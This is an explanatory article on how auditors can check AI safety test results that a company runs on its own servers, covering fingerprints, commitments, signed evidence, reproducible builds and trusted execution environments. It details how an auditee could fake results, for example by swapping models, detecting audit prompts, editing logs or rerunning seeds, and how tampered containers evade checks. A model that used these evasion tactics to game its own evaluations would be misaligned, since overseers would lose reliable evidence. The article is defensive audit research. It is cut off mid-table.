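# Verifying machine-learning audits that the audited party runs: fingerprints, signed evidence and trusted execution environments

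## When the audited company runs the tests itself

In an AI audit, an independent party (the auditor) examines an AI system, or the company that makes it (the auditee), to find out whether the company's claims are true. Most audits involve tests. Someone gives the system a fixed list of questions or tasks, and a person or a program grades the answers to produce a score, such as the share of answers that were harmful. Often the auditee runs these tests on its own computers and sends the auditor the score, perhaps with some supporting files.

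The auditor then has to decide whether to believe a number it did not see anyone produce. Computer security offers several techniques for checking such a report. The two sides can compare short fingerprints of the files, seal the software in a package, sign the evidence, and run the test inside a processor that signs a statement of which software it loaded. The field is young, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists "verifiable audits" among its unsolved technical questions.

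Demand for outside audits is growing. The EU has been able to enforce its AI Act against makers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* treats outside evaluators as a key element of assessing the most serious risks under Article 55, though its criteria for independence were still a proposal in October 2026. Illinois will require large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

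### Why the company ends up running the tests

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, together with the software that runs them. Anyone who has a copy can run the model, sell it or train its safeguards away. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that companies guard the weights because of the capital invested in them, the intellectual property and the potential for dangerous use. The researchers know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights just so that it could keep its test questions secret. Evaluators who do get close to the weights tend to have deep ties to the company, and some are employees.

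Data is another obstacle, since a test may use customers' conversations or medical records, which the company cannot lawfully pass on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, mentions privacy law, trade secrets, and export controls that may stop foreign nationals from seeing certain information. A model's answers can also be too sensitive to share if they concern a subject such as nuclear technology.

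The test questions may be secret as well. A company that tests whether its model helps people make chemical weapons has good reason not to circulate the test. Auditors also keep questions secret, because a question loses its value once it leaks into a model's training data and the model learns the answer. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of the 31 models examined. The auditor therefore does not want to give its questions to the company, which does not want to release its model.

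Finally, some systems are hard to move because the public uses more than the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues list the other parts: standing instructions to the model, filters on inputs and outputs, rules that send requests to different models, search engines, tools, memory and monitoring. An auditor who took only the weights would be missing these parts, which run across the company's own servers and change often.

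### What the other arrangements cost

Handing over the weights gives the auditor the most freedom. It can run any test as often as it likes, look inside the model, and do both without showing the company its questions. If the weights are public, the auditor can simply download them. If the model is closed, the company bears nearly all the risk. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, a guide from a nonprofit that builds privacy software, points out that even with a signed confidentiality agreement it is almost impossible to enforce what someone does with information after receiving it. The auditor needs machines large enough to run the model and must protect the weights from theft. It must also check whether its copy matches the model that customers get.

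Access through an interface is much less of a burden on the company. The auditor sends questions over the internet, as a customer would. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only this kind of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) calls it black-box access, and distinguishes it from grey-box access (a limited view of the model's internal states) and white-box access (a full view). Greater access puts the company's secrets at greater risk, and even grey-box access may be enough to reveal details of the model's design.

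The interface mostly disadvantages the auditor, because the company sees every question in plain text and chooses which system answers it. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyses the case where a company recognises the auditor's questions and answers them with a doctored model.

A company that runs the tests itself can change the verdict by altering very few answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates this for demographic parity, a fairness test that compares how often a model gives a certain decision to members of two groups. Suppose the auditor sends 400 questions, 200 for each group. Changing one answer moves one group's rate by 1/200, or 0.005, so a company whose gap between the groups exceeds the limit by 0.01 has to change only two answers. The auditor can plant questions whose true output it already knows, and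 it catches the company if any of those answers are altered. But if the auditor plants 40 such questions among the 400, and the company picks its two answers at random, the chance of catching it is only 1 − (360/400 × 359/399), or about 19%.

The remaining option is to send inspectors. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk-assessment staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. It cannot veto what METR publishes but can demand redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

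A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on tighter terms. One of the organisations, Apollo Research, sends a team of six for four months, and may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

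Inspectors on site see far more than an interface can show them, but the company has to admit people it did not hire. Inspections are also expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very loosely, $300,000 to $600,000 for a limited audit lasting from several weeks to a few months, $1 million or more for a deeper one, and several million dollars a year for continuous oversight. An inspector on the premises also does not necessarily run the test. OpenMined describes the US government's research data centres, where approved outside researchers write code on a secure computer to analyse confidential statistics, then leave without any results. An employee reviews the code, runs it and sends them the output.

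### An example, and how the number could be wrong

Suppose a company offers a public chatbot and agrees on a test with an auditor. They choose 1,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, a version of the model, its settings, and a program that grades each answer as harmful or harmless. The company runs the test on its own servers without the auditor present. The next morning, the auditor receives a report that 16 of the 1,000 answers, or 1.6%, were harmful.

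That figure can be wrong in many ways. The company may have tested a different model from the one the public uses. Developers keep many versions of a model, including training snapshots, internal research versions and variants for particular customers, and one of these may behave much better than the public chatbot. The company could also swap models after the test. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, describe an auditor who correctly certifies one model, after which a malicious provider deploys a different one and users cannot tell.

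A company may test the right model with different settings from the public version. If it uses a strict filter for the test and a looser one in public, the score is misleading even though the weights are identical. This can also happen without any intent to deceive, when a company changes a filter threshold or adds a tool after the audit and the old result no longer describes the product. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift.

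Someone may have edited the number. If the test found 61 harmful answers, a person could easily change the count to 16 and delete 45 of those answers from the log so that the two agree. The company may also have sent an old result, such as one from a test of last spring's model, with a new date. Or it may have run the test many times and reported the most favourable run. Trask and colleagues cite a similar case, in which a developer tried 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and published the best.

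Then there are plain mistakes, which I suspect are the likeliest of the lot in ordinary practice.

A company that tests its own model can report wrong results by accident. An engineer might mistype a file path and load last week's weights, or the grading program might crash at prompt 800 and a script might count the remaining 200 answers as harmless. Auditors in finance distinguish between error and fraud, and Brundage and colleagues apply the distinction to AI, arguing that a modest audit may well catch errors but is less likely to catch deliberate deception. Most of the techniques below work regardless of the company's motives. If the company tested the wrong weights file, the file's fingerprint won't match the agreed one, whether somebody swapped the file on purpose or by accident.

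### Four tools

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash, digest or fingerprint. The same file always gives the same hash, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. For example, SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. A hash does not reveal the contents of a large file such as a model's weights, so a company can give an auditor the hash of its model without sharing the model.

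A digital signature is a value that someone computes from a file with a secret key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show that the contents are true, so the company in the example can produce a valid signature for a file that reports a false 1.6%.

A container image is a packaged file system that holds a program and the libraries it needs, so the program behaves much the same on different machines. Like any other data, an image has a hash, which the auditor and auditee can use to refer to exactly the same package. Packaging does not stop the machine's owner from interfering with a container while it runs.

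An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a region of a processor whose memory the machine's owner cannot read or alter with software, if the hardware works as designed. Trask and colleagues, who used one to test a Google DeepMind model with questions hidden from the company, describe how it works. The manufacturer puts secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. When an enclave starts, the chip encrypts its memory with a temporary key and signs a hash of the software inside. An auditor anywhere can check that signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the hash with the one it expects. The auditor also sends a nonce, a fresh random number that the signed reply must include, so the company cannot pass off an old reply as a new one.

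### Six premises

The auditor would like to accept the claim that a particular system produced a particular score. In the example, the claim is that the company's chatbot gave 16 harmful answers to the agreed 1,000 prompts. The claim holds only if all of the following are true.

1. The code, settings, model and data are the ones the two sides agreed on. Otherwise the 1.6% may belong to a better-behaved model, a stricter filter or an easier set of prompts.
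2. The company built the running software from the source code that the auditor reviewed, and nobody could alter it. People review source code as text, but computers usually run a translated version of it, and a harmless text is no help if the company built the program from a different one.
3. The evidence reached the auditor unaltered, fresh and whole. This excludes the edited count, last spring's result and the log with 45 answers missing.
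4. The hardware shows that this software produced this score. Without that link the auditor may hold a correct list of ingredients and a number that somebody typed in by hand.
5. The hardware is sound. A signed statement from a chip is worth little if an attacker has extracted the chip's key.
6. The score bears on the system people use. The company could run an impeccable test of the agreed model and offer the public another.

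Each premise can fail while the other five hold, so good evidence for one does not make up for weak evidence for another. If the auditor is 95% sure of each premise, and the premises are independent, it should be only about 74% sure that all six are true (0.95⁶). If they are not independent, the figure can lie anywhere from 70% to 95%. The auditor can never be more confident in the whole claim than in its least certain premise. For example, an auditor that has checked every fingerprint still knows rather little about the chatbot if it has no idea whether the public gets the same model.

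## Fingerprints of code, settings, models and data

To check that the company tested what was agreed, the auditor and the company first record the hash of every file that matters. During the test, the software hashes the files it loads, and the auditor compares these hashes with the agreed ones. If the test runs in an enclave, the hardware signs the hashes made during the test, so the company can't simply copy the agreed list.

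This only works if the company cannot find two different files with the same hash. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible files than the 2²⁵⁶ possible SHA-256 outputs, but a good hash function makes them infeasible to find. Cryptographers call this collision resistance. It matters in an audit because the company usually chooses the model. If it could make a safe model and an unsafe one with the same hash, it could test the safe one and sell the unsafe one, and every fingerprint would match.

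The best general way to find a collision is to hash files until two have the same hash. For SHA-256, this takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which would take about 11 billion years at 10²¹ files a second. Researchers produced collisions for two older functions, MD5 in 2004 and SHA-1 in 2017, so an auditor should accept neither.

Preimage resistance means that nobody can work backwards from a hash to a file that produces it, so a company can hand over the hash of secret weights. Second-preimage resistance means that nobody can find a different file with the same hash as a given file. This prevents the company from replacing the auditor's list of prompts with an easier list that has the same hash.

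### Committing to a value before the test

Preimage resistance doesn't hide an input that someone can guess. Suppose the company wants to commit in advance to having its safety filter on or off, without telling the auditor yet. It hashes the word "true" and sends the result, which begins b5bea41b. The auditor hashes "true" and "false" (whose hash begins fcbcf165) and sees which one the company chose. The same method would reveal a temperature setting, a date or a filter threshold with a hundred possible values.

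To prevent this guessing, the company joins a salt, a long random number, to the value before hashing. The auditor can no longer find the value by trying the candidates, because it would have to guess the salt too. The company later reveals the value and the salt, and the auditor recomputes the hash. The company can't change the value before then, because it would need to find a collision, meaning a different value and salt that give the same hash. Cryptographers call this a commitment.

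Unpublished weights need no salt, because nobody can guess billions of numbers. But if the company's chatbot runs an unmodified public model, anyone can hash the well-known public models and find the one that matches.

Committing to a file before the test gives much stronger evidence than publishing its hash afterwards. The later hash shows which file the company used, but the company may have tried several and picked the one it liked. In the chatbot example, the company reported 16 harmful answers out of 1,000. Suppose each prompt has the same independent 1.6% chance of drawing a harmful answer, and the company runs the test 20 times with different random seeds (the numbers that start off the model's random choices). The lowest of the 20 counts will typically be about 9, so the company can report 0.9% and publish a correct hash for every file. If it had to commit to one seed beforehand,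 it could not choose the seed that gave the lowest count.

The company should commit to a model before it sees the prompts. Otherwise it can test its models on them in private and commit to the best-behaved one. The auditor can commit to the prompts at the same time by sending a salted hash of the list, so that the company can later check that the auditor did not switch to harder questions.

If the auditor has never seen a file, the file's hash only lets it recognize that the file is the same one when the hash appears again. The auditor cannot tell from the hash whether the file contains the public chatbot's weights or something else.

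### What the list must contain

A score depends on more than the model and the questions. If something that affects the score is missing from the list of fingerprinted items, the company can change it, by accident or on purpose, and every fingerprint will still match.

| Item | What could change if nobody hashes it |
|---|---|
| Weights | The company tests last week's version or a better-behaved variant |
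| Tokenizer (the file that cuts text into numbered pieces for the model) | The model receives different input from the same prompt |
| Prompts, with any standing instructions to the model | The questions get easier, or the model gets an extra warning |
| Test code, including the grader | The program counts fewer answers as harmful |
| Sampling settings | A low limit on length cuts answers off before the harmful part |
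| Library versions | A new release changes a default or fixes a bug |
| Random seeds | The company repeats the run until it likes the result |

If another AI model does the grading, its weights, instructions and settings belong on the list too.

In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, published several years ago, Stokes, England and Kane proposed fingerprinting a whole machine-learning system to stop attackers from tampering with training. Their method hashes the datasets, source code, software packages, containers and finished model, and collects the hashes in a signed file called a manifest.

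*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) runs the test inside an enclave, which ties the model's accuracy to the hashes of the model and test data by signing all three together. The enclave's launch measurement includes the test program and its libraries. Laminator handled only small models on ordinary processors.

Its successor covers language models and the graphics processors (GPUs) that run them. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, published in January, list what their system records for an evaluation:

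- the hash of the model
- the hash of the tokenizer
- the hash of the test dataset
- the hash of the resulting score
- a signed statement of the GPU's configuration, if a GPU did the work.

The launch measurement again covers the test software. The list has no entry for sampling settings or seeds, although the same researchers include a hash of the configuration file when they record a training run. The omission does little harm in a multiple-choice test, where the program can compare the probabilities the model gives to the four letters. For a chatbot that writes free-form answers, an auditor should add the settings and seeds to the list. Even then, a repeated run may give different answers because of how GPUs do arithmetic.

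### Two settings files for one test

A hash changes with every character, including characters that make no difference to the test. Here are two settings files for the chatbot:

```
{"temperature": 0.7, "top_p": 1.0, "max_tokens": 512, "seed": 41}
```

```
{"seed": 41, "max_tokens": 512, "temperature": 0.70}
```

Temperature and top_p control how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. Suppose one settings file sets temperature to 0.7 and top_p to 1.0, while a second lists the settings in another order, writes 0.7 as 0.70 and leaves out top_p. If the software uses 1.0 whenever top_p is missing, both files produce the same test. Their hashes still differ, so an auditor who compares them gets a false alarm.

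The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the company keeps the second file but updates the software to a version that uses 0.9 when top_p is missing. The file's hash still matches, so an auditor who checks only that file would not notice that the model now runs with a different setting.

Both problems go away if the two sides agree on a single way to write the file, called a canonical form. They might put the settings in alphabetical order, remove the spaces, write decimals with two places and include every setting, even those left at their defaults:

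```
{"max_tokens":512,"seed":41,"temperature":"0.70","top_p":"1.00"}
```

Equivalent settings now give the same text and therefore the same hash, while a changed default gives a different hash. Stokes and colleagues use canonical forms of two common data formats, JSON (plain text, as above) and CBOR (binary). The decimals in the last example are in quotation marks because computers can round the same decimal differently. Duddu and colleagues require decimals to be written as text in the part of their records that the checker compares.

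Models and datasets have the same problem on a larger scale. If a developer saves identical weights in two file formats, or splits them into ten files instead of twelve, the hashes will differ. A mismatch therefore shows that the files differ, possibly for an innocent reason. Stokes and colleagues handle conversions by letting a manifest point to the original file's manifest, so a checker can trace the steps between them.

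### Checking one piece of a large file

If a company hashes a whole dataset at once, anyone checking one part must read all of it. A Merkle tree avoids this. For a dataset split into 1,024 pieces, or shards, the company hashes each shard, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512 hashes. It repeats the pairing until, after ten rounds in total, one hash remains. The company commits to this hash, called the root.

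Later the auditor asks for shard 300. The company sends the shard with ten hashes, one for each level of the tree. The auditor hashes the shard, joins the result to the first of the ten hashes, hashes the pair, and repeats this with each remaining hash. If the final result equals the root, the shard is the one the company committed to. The ten hashes total 320 bytes. For a one-terabyte dataset, the auditor would read about a gigabyte.

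Doubling the number of shards adds one hash to the check, so a dataset of 74 million records needs 27 hashes. The method also lets the auditor reveal one secret prompt without revealing the others. Each prompt should have its own salt, because the hashes used in the check include that of the neighbouring prompt, and somebody could use it to confirm a guess at that prompt.

Checking one of the 1,024 shards does not verify the others. An auditor who checks ten shards at random has about a 1% chance of finding an alteration if the company altered one shard, and about a 64% chance if it altered 100.

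### Data that changes after hashing

A file can change after it is hashed and before it is used. Because the company controls the disk, it could let the software hash the genuine dataset, then swap in another for the test or training run. The report would then contain the correct hash of a dataset that was not used in the run.

Laminator closes this gap by hashing each file while reading it into the enclave's protected memory. The program then works only from the protected copy, so it uses the same bytes it hashed. This works well when the data fits in memory, but training sets for language models often do not fit. The Pile, a public collection of text, takes up more than 800 gigabytes, and training software normally leaves such a dataset on disk and reads each record as needed.

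If the software added each record to an ordinary running hash as it arrived, the result would depend on the order of the records. Training reads them in random order, so each run would give a different hash and the auditor would have nothing to compare it with. Stokes and colleagues suggested hashing each batch of records separately, which works in any order. But developers choose the batch size by experiment, so whoever prepares the dataset has to compute hashes for every size the developers might try.

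Chantasantitam and colleagues use a hash that does not depend on order. It works on a multiset, a collection in which order doesn't matter but repeats count. Clarke, Devadas and colleagues (2003), in *Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and Their Application to Memory Integrity Checking*, invented this kind of hash for a similar problem, a secure processor that has to keep its data in memory chips it does not trust. The formula is

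MSH(M) = h(b₁)^m₁ × h(b₂)^m₂ × … × h(bₙ)^mₙ (mod q)

Here b₁ to bₙ are the different entries, m₁ to mₙ are the number of times the software read each one, h is a hash function that turns an entry into a number, and q is a large prime. "Mod q" means taking the remainder after division by q. The order in which the software reads the entries doesn't affect the hash, because multiplication gives the same answer in any order. The software only has to store one number, which it multiplies by h(b) each time it reads an entry b.

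In a toy example with q = 23, three entries hash to 5, 12 and 20. Multiplying them in that order gives 5 × 12 = 60, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 23, and then 14 × 20 = 280, which leaves 4. The order 20, 5, 12 gives 20 × 5 = 100, which leaves 8, and then 8 × 12 = 96, which also leaves 4. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime.

Each entry is a record joined to its index, its position in the dataset. Without the index, the company could supply record 5 when the software requests record 2, and vice versa. The total would be the same, but the company would control the order of training, which can affect what the model learns. With the index, the software would hash "record 5, position 2", which isn't an entry in the honest dataset, so the total would be wrong.

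A multiset hash requires the software to read every record exactly once, so it does not suit a test that uses a sample of a larger dataset. Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend a Merkle tree for such tests, though checking each read takes longer. A multiset hash also reveals tampering only at the end, when somebody compares the totals, while a tree reveals it at the first bad record. The publisher of a dataset has probably released only an ordinary hash, but the enclave can read the dataset once, compute both hashes and sign the pair. This took 337.5 seconds for a hundredth of BookCorpus, a collection of text from unpublished books. At that rate, the full collection would take a little over nine hours, and the enclave would need to do it only once.

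Clarke and colleagues proved that finding two collections with the same multiset hash is as hard as the discrete logarithm problem, which means recovering x from the remainder of gˣ. A large quantum computer could solve that problem. A more immediate concern is that Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, so an auditor can't rule out that the discrete logarithm problem is affected.

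SHA-256 is probably safe. The companies say that the US government's post-quantum standards are unaffected, and one of those standards relies entirely on hash functions, including SHA-256. Clarke and colleagues also described a multiset hash based on a different problem, finding short vectors in a lattice. It runs faster, but its hashes are much longer.

### What the hashing costs

Laminator added little running time, even in an early version. *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of that version on 60,000 small images. Training took 514 seconds, starting the enclave took another 36.5 seconds, and producing the signed proof took about 5 milliseconds. The full system added at most 0.35% to the time of an accuracy test. The largest of its models had under 15 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

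Signing every answer added much more overhead, at 40% to almost 4,000% of the time taken to produce the answer itself. Duddu and colleagues found that the enclave could save time by having the hardware attest to a signing key once and then using that key for each answer. Their table lists the overhead of this method as 0.17% to 1.17%, but the times in the same table give 17% to 117%, apparently because the listed figures were not multiplied by 100.

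Chantasantitam and colleagues tested the newer system on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and an Intel processor with TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines (enclaves that hold a whole virtual machine). They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and used three larger open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-Mini, for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task), evaluation and chat. They fine-tuned on about 52,000 instructions with answers and evaluated on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and 3,003 German–English translations. The chat questions came from CoQA, a dataset of conversations about short stories.

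Each result is the average of five runs, compared with the same work in the same kind of enclave without the hashing, so these figures exclude the overhead of the enclave itself. In the first five rows of the table, the software reads the data from disk as it needs it.

| Task | Without hashing | With hashing | Reported cost | Cost against the time without hashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics on all of BookCorpus | 331.73 min | 576.97 min | 42.5% | 74% |
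| Preparing 1/100 of BookCorpus for training | 236.12 s | 378.62 s | 37.6% | 60% |
| Training GPT-2 on BookCorpus | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 11.2% | 12.6% |
| One question to Llama-3.1-8B | 14.54 s | 43.31 s | 66.4% | 198% |
| A chat of 50 questions with Llama-3.1-8B | 227.02 s | 256.19 s | 11.4% | 12.8% |

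The two overhead columns differ because Chantasantitam and colleagues divide the extra time by the total time with hashing. Hashing added 245 minutes to the BookCorpus statistics job, which is 42.5% of the new total of 577 minutes but 74% of the original 332 minutes. The second figure is more useful for planning an audit. The paper's summary reports an overhead of less than 11% for common operations, but the reported figures for MMLU and the chat are slightly higher, even by the researchers' own method.

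The multiset hash takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record, whatever the task. This is a large overhead for computing statistics, which takes only 4 milliseconds per record, but a small one for fine-tuning, which takes hundreds. A variant based on elliptic curves, another setting for the discrete logarithm problem, cut the hashing time for the statistics task by 47%. However, the simple version tested takes different amounts of time for different inputs, so it could leak private data.

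When the whole dataset fits in memory, the software can use an ordinary hash, which adds almost no time. The statistics run took 339.16 minutes with the hash and 339.09 without it, a difference of about 0.02%. Audits can normally use this method because test sets are small. MMLU occupied 28 megabytes of memory for Llama. Reading it from disk with the multiset hash saved about 15 megabytes but raised the test's overhead from 2.6% to 12.6%, which isn't worthwhile. The multiset hash is useful mainly for claims about training data.

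In an audit of 1,000 prompts, the model takes the longest to fingerprint. Hashing the 15 gigabytes of Llama's weights took about 27 seconds, which is why the proof for a single question took so long. At that speed, a one-terabyte model would take about half an hour. A company could shorten this by hashing pieces of the file on many processor cores and combining the hashes in a Merkle tree.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches a simplified model of a protocol for possible attacks. They found that an attacker who controls the disk and network cannot get altered inputs past the checker, assuming that the hardware is sound and the hash functions are perfect.

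Data can also change after it has reached memory. Chantasantitam's later thesis, *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems* (2026), points out that hashes taken when a system starts cannot reveal an attacker who loads a different model or corrupts the weights while the system runs. The thesis proposes EVOLVE, which monitors the program's access to memory and checks that only the right part of memory changes the output. So far Chantasantitam has tried it on software that routes requests between classifiers, a much smaller job than running a large language model.

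### A fingerprint does not describe behaviour

A hash identifies a file but doesn't show what the file does. Changing one parameter of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model very slightly leaves its behavior almost exactly the same but produces a completely different hash. An auditor can't tell from a hash whether a model has a hidden backdoor, or from two different hashes whether the models are similar.

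Computer security ran into this problem around 2004, when the industry was building chips that hashed a computer's software as it started up, so that a distant party could decide whether to trust the machine. Sadeghi and Stüble objected in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* that the distant party wants to know whether the machine has certain properties, such as keeping programs separate from one another, not which software it runs. To get from a list of hashes to such a property, somebody would have to analyse every version of every operating system, and they thought it "very difficult, if not impossible" to judge the trustworthiness of such complex systems. Every security update would also change the hashes and make the old judgement obsolete.

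They suggested that a trusted third party examine a configuration and certify that it has the required property. The distant party then needs only the certificate and proof that the machine runs the certified configuration. Laminator and its successor replace part of that examination with a test. The enclave runs the test and signs the score together with the model's hash. If the company later proves that a model with the same hash answered a customer's question, the customer knows how that model scored on the test.

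That fact is useful only if the test is sound. Duddu and colleagues note that their method shows which computation took place, not whether it was the right one. If the agreed grading program has a bug that marks every answer harmless, the chatbot will score 0% and every fingerprint will still match.

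## Sealed containers and the link from source code to running software

Matching fingerprints don't show that the company built the running software from the source code the auditor reviewed, or that nobody altered the software during the test. The company might answer that it ran the test in a sealed container, but "sealed" has several meanings, and a container may meet only some of them.

### What "sealed" can mean

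In the simplest sense, a container is sealed when its image has a fixed digest. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) describes an image as a stack of read-only layers, each holding the files that one build step added, changed or deleted. The steps come from a recipe called a Dockerfile, after Docker, the most widely used tool for building images. Each layer has a hash, a short file called the manifest lists these hashes, and the hash of the manifest is the image's digest. Changing a file in any layer therefore changes the digest.

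A version tag gives no such guarantee. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, uses both ways of naming an image of the Python programming language:

```
python:3.11-slim
python:3.11@sha256:5be4...
```

The first line ends in a tag, a label that the publisher can move to a different image at any time. The second ends in a digest (shortened here), which always refers to the same image. Suppose the company reports that it ran `safety-test:v2`, but an engineer moved the v2 tag last week to an image with a more lenient grading program. An auditor who downloads v2 today gets the new image and can't tell from the name which image produced the score.

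A digest describes the image at startup, so "sealed" may also mean that nobody can log in afterwards. Trask and colleagues describe an enclave that runs SSH, the standard remote-login program, with its firewall off. An administrator could wait until the enclave has sent out its signed hash, then log in and change the code. In the chatbot example, the administrator could change the count of harmful answers from 61 to 16, even though all the machine's files matched when it started. Trask and colleagues recommend an operating system with SSH, keyboard, mouse and screen disabled.

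A third kind of seal restricts outgoing network traffic, which helps prevent the program from leaking the auditor's secret prompts. It also protects the score, because a program with an open connection could forward every prompt to a better-behaved model on another server and return that model's answers, and the image's digest would still match.

The machine could also start containers other than the agreed one, and one of them might interfere with the test. A policy can prevent this by listing the only images the machine will start. If the processor signs the policy's hash, the auditor can check which list was in force.

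### From the reviewed code to the running program

In 2020, attackers broke into the build server of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and swapped in a malicious source file during the build. The company's code repository stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) discusses this attack and a 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools, in which the malicious file was in the package that the maintainers sent out for building but not in the public repository.

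Attackers tampered with SolarWinds's build process without the company's knowledge. An audited company controls its own build machine, so it could deliberately show the auditor an honest grading program and build the image from another one.

### Reproducible builds

The most direct check is to repeat the build. If the build is reproducible, anyone who starts from the same source code and uses the same tools gets a bit-identical result. The auditor can build the image, compute its digest and compare it with the digest of the image that the company ran. This requires no trust in the company's build machine. The auditor can also leave the rebuilding to others. Trask and colleagues point out that a single honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a swapped image.

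Few builds are reproducible without extra work. Compilers (the programs that translate source code) may insert the date, the name of the folder they ran in or a random identifier into their output. Files may also be archived in whatever order the disk lists them. Solarin sampled 2,000 public code repositories with Dockerfiles and managed to build an image from 1,123 of them. Two builds in a row gave the same digest for only 30 of these (2.7%). Standardising the timestamps made another 209 match, but the remaining 884 (78.7%) still differed. Solarin ran both builds on the same kind of machine, so an outsider using a different kind would probably get fewer matches.

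Rebuilding an image from its own recipe can produce tiny differences. When Solarin rebuilt an official image of the Go programming language this way, two of the five layers differed from the original, one by nine bytes and the other by two. A hash comparison can detect such differences but can't show whether they are harmless or a backdoor.

Enclave software ought to do better, because a launch measurement is of little use to someone who can't connect it to source code. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 enclave applications from a public list and from the cloud marketplaces of Microsoft and Google. Of these, 88 lacked either the source code or a reference value to compare with. The researchers reproduced ten of the remaining 27, three of them only after the developers supplied unpublished information. That leaves 91% that they could not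 reproduce. They traced some of the failures to particular causes:

| Project | Why the rebuilt version differed | Did the developers' help solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| CCF, a Microsoft framework for shared applications | The official build ran in a folder with a particular name | Yes |
| Gramine, which runs ordinary programs in Intel enclaves | The official build used a different operating system from the documented one | Yes |
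| MongoDB-SGX, a database | Each build creates a new certificate | No |
| Secret Network (Intel SGX version), a blockchain | The developers sign the program with a secret key | No |
| Ternoa, a blockchain | The developers no longer know all the required components | No |

Most of these obstacles are mundane, and better documentation would remove several of them. Wilde and colleagues found that three of the seven non-academic projects that used tools such as Nix, which fix the exact version of every component, were reproducible, compared with only three of the 57 projects with no clear build system. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) also used Nix, because Amazon's standard tool for packaging enclave images generally does not produce reproducible ones. Even the enclave test of a Google DeepMind model relied on an operating system whose builds outsiders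 could not reproduce.

The larger obstacle seems to be that few developers try to make their builds reproducible. Wilde and colleagues interviewed 12 developers of enclave software, and ten said that they neither prioritised reproducibility nor considered it during development. Before the test, an auditor should therefore ask for the full build recipe and do a trial rebuild, because afterwards the company may no longer know which components it used, as happened with Ternoa.

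### Attestable builds

Hugenroth and colleagues propose that the company run the build once, inside an enclave, and have the hardware sign a record of what went in and what came out. They call this an attestable build. The auditor checks the signature and does not have to repeat the build, so it doesn't matter if a second build would give different bytes. It works like this:

1. The host machine starts a fresh enclave from a public image, which contains the compiler and a small supervising program.
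2. The supervising program creates a sandbox, a restricted area inside the enclave.
3. Software in the sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions and reports their hash to the supervising program, which accepts only one such report.
4. The build runs in the sandbox, and the sandbox reports the hash of the finished program.
5. The hardware signs a statement containing the launch measurement of the enclave, the hash of the source code and the hash of the finished program.
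6. The company publishes the statement with the program and records it in a transparency log.

A build runs instructions written by the software's developers, so without the sandbox, a malicious build script could replace the recorded hash of the source code. In an audit, the company usually writes those scripts, so the enclave has to protect its records from both the company's code and the company's administrators.

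The prototype ran on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, in which separate Amazon hardware and software isolate the enclave. The researchers deliberately chose difficult software. They built five packages that Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, had not yet made reproducible, along with four other small projects, the Linux kernel, and Clang, a large compiler. None of the projects needed source code changes.

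Starting the enclave took about 42 seconds on average. The table compares the other times with those for an ordinary sandbox outside an enclave. The hardened sandbox intercepts every request that the build makes to the operating system.

| Build | Ordinary sandbox, no enclave | Enclave with ordinary sandbox | Enclave with hardened sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
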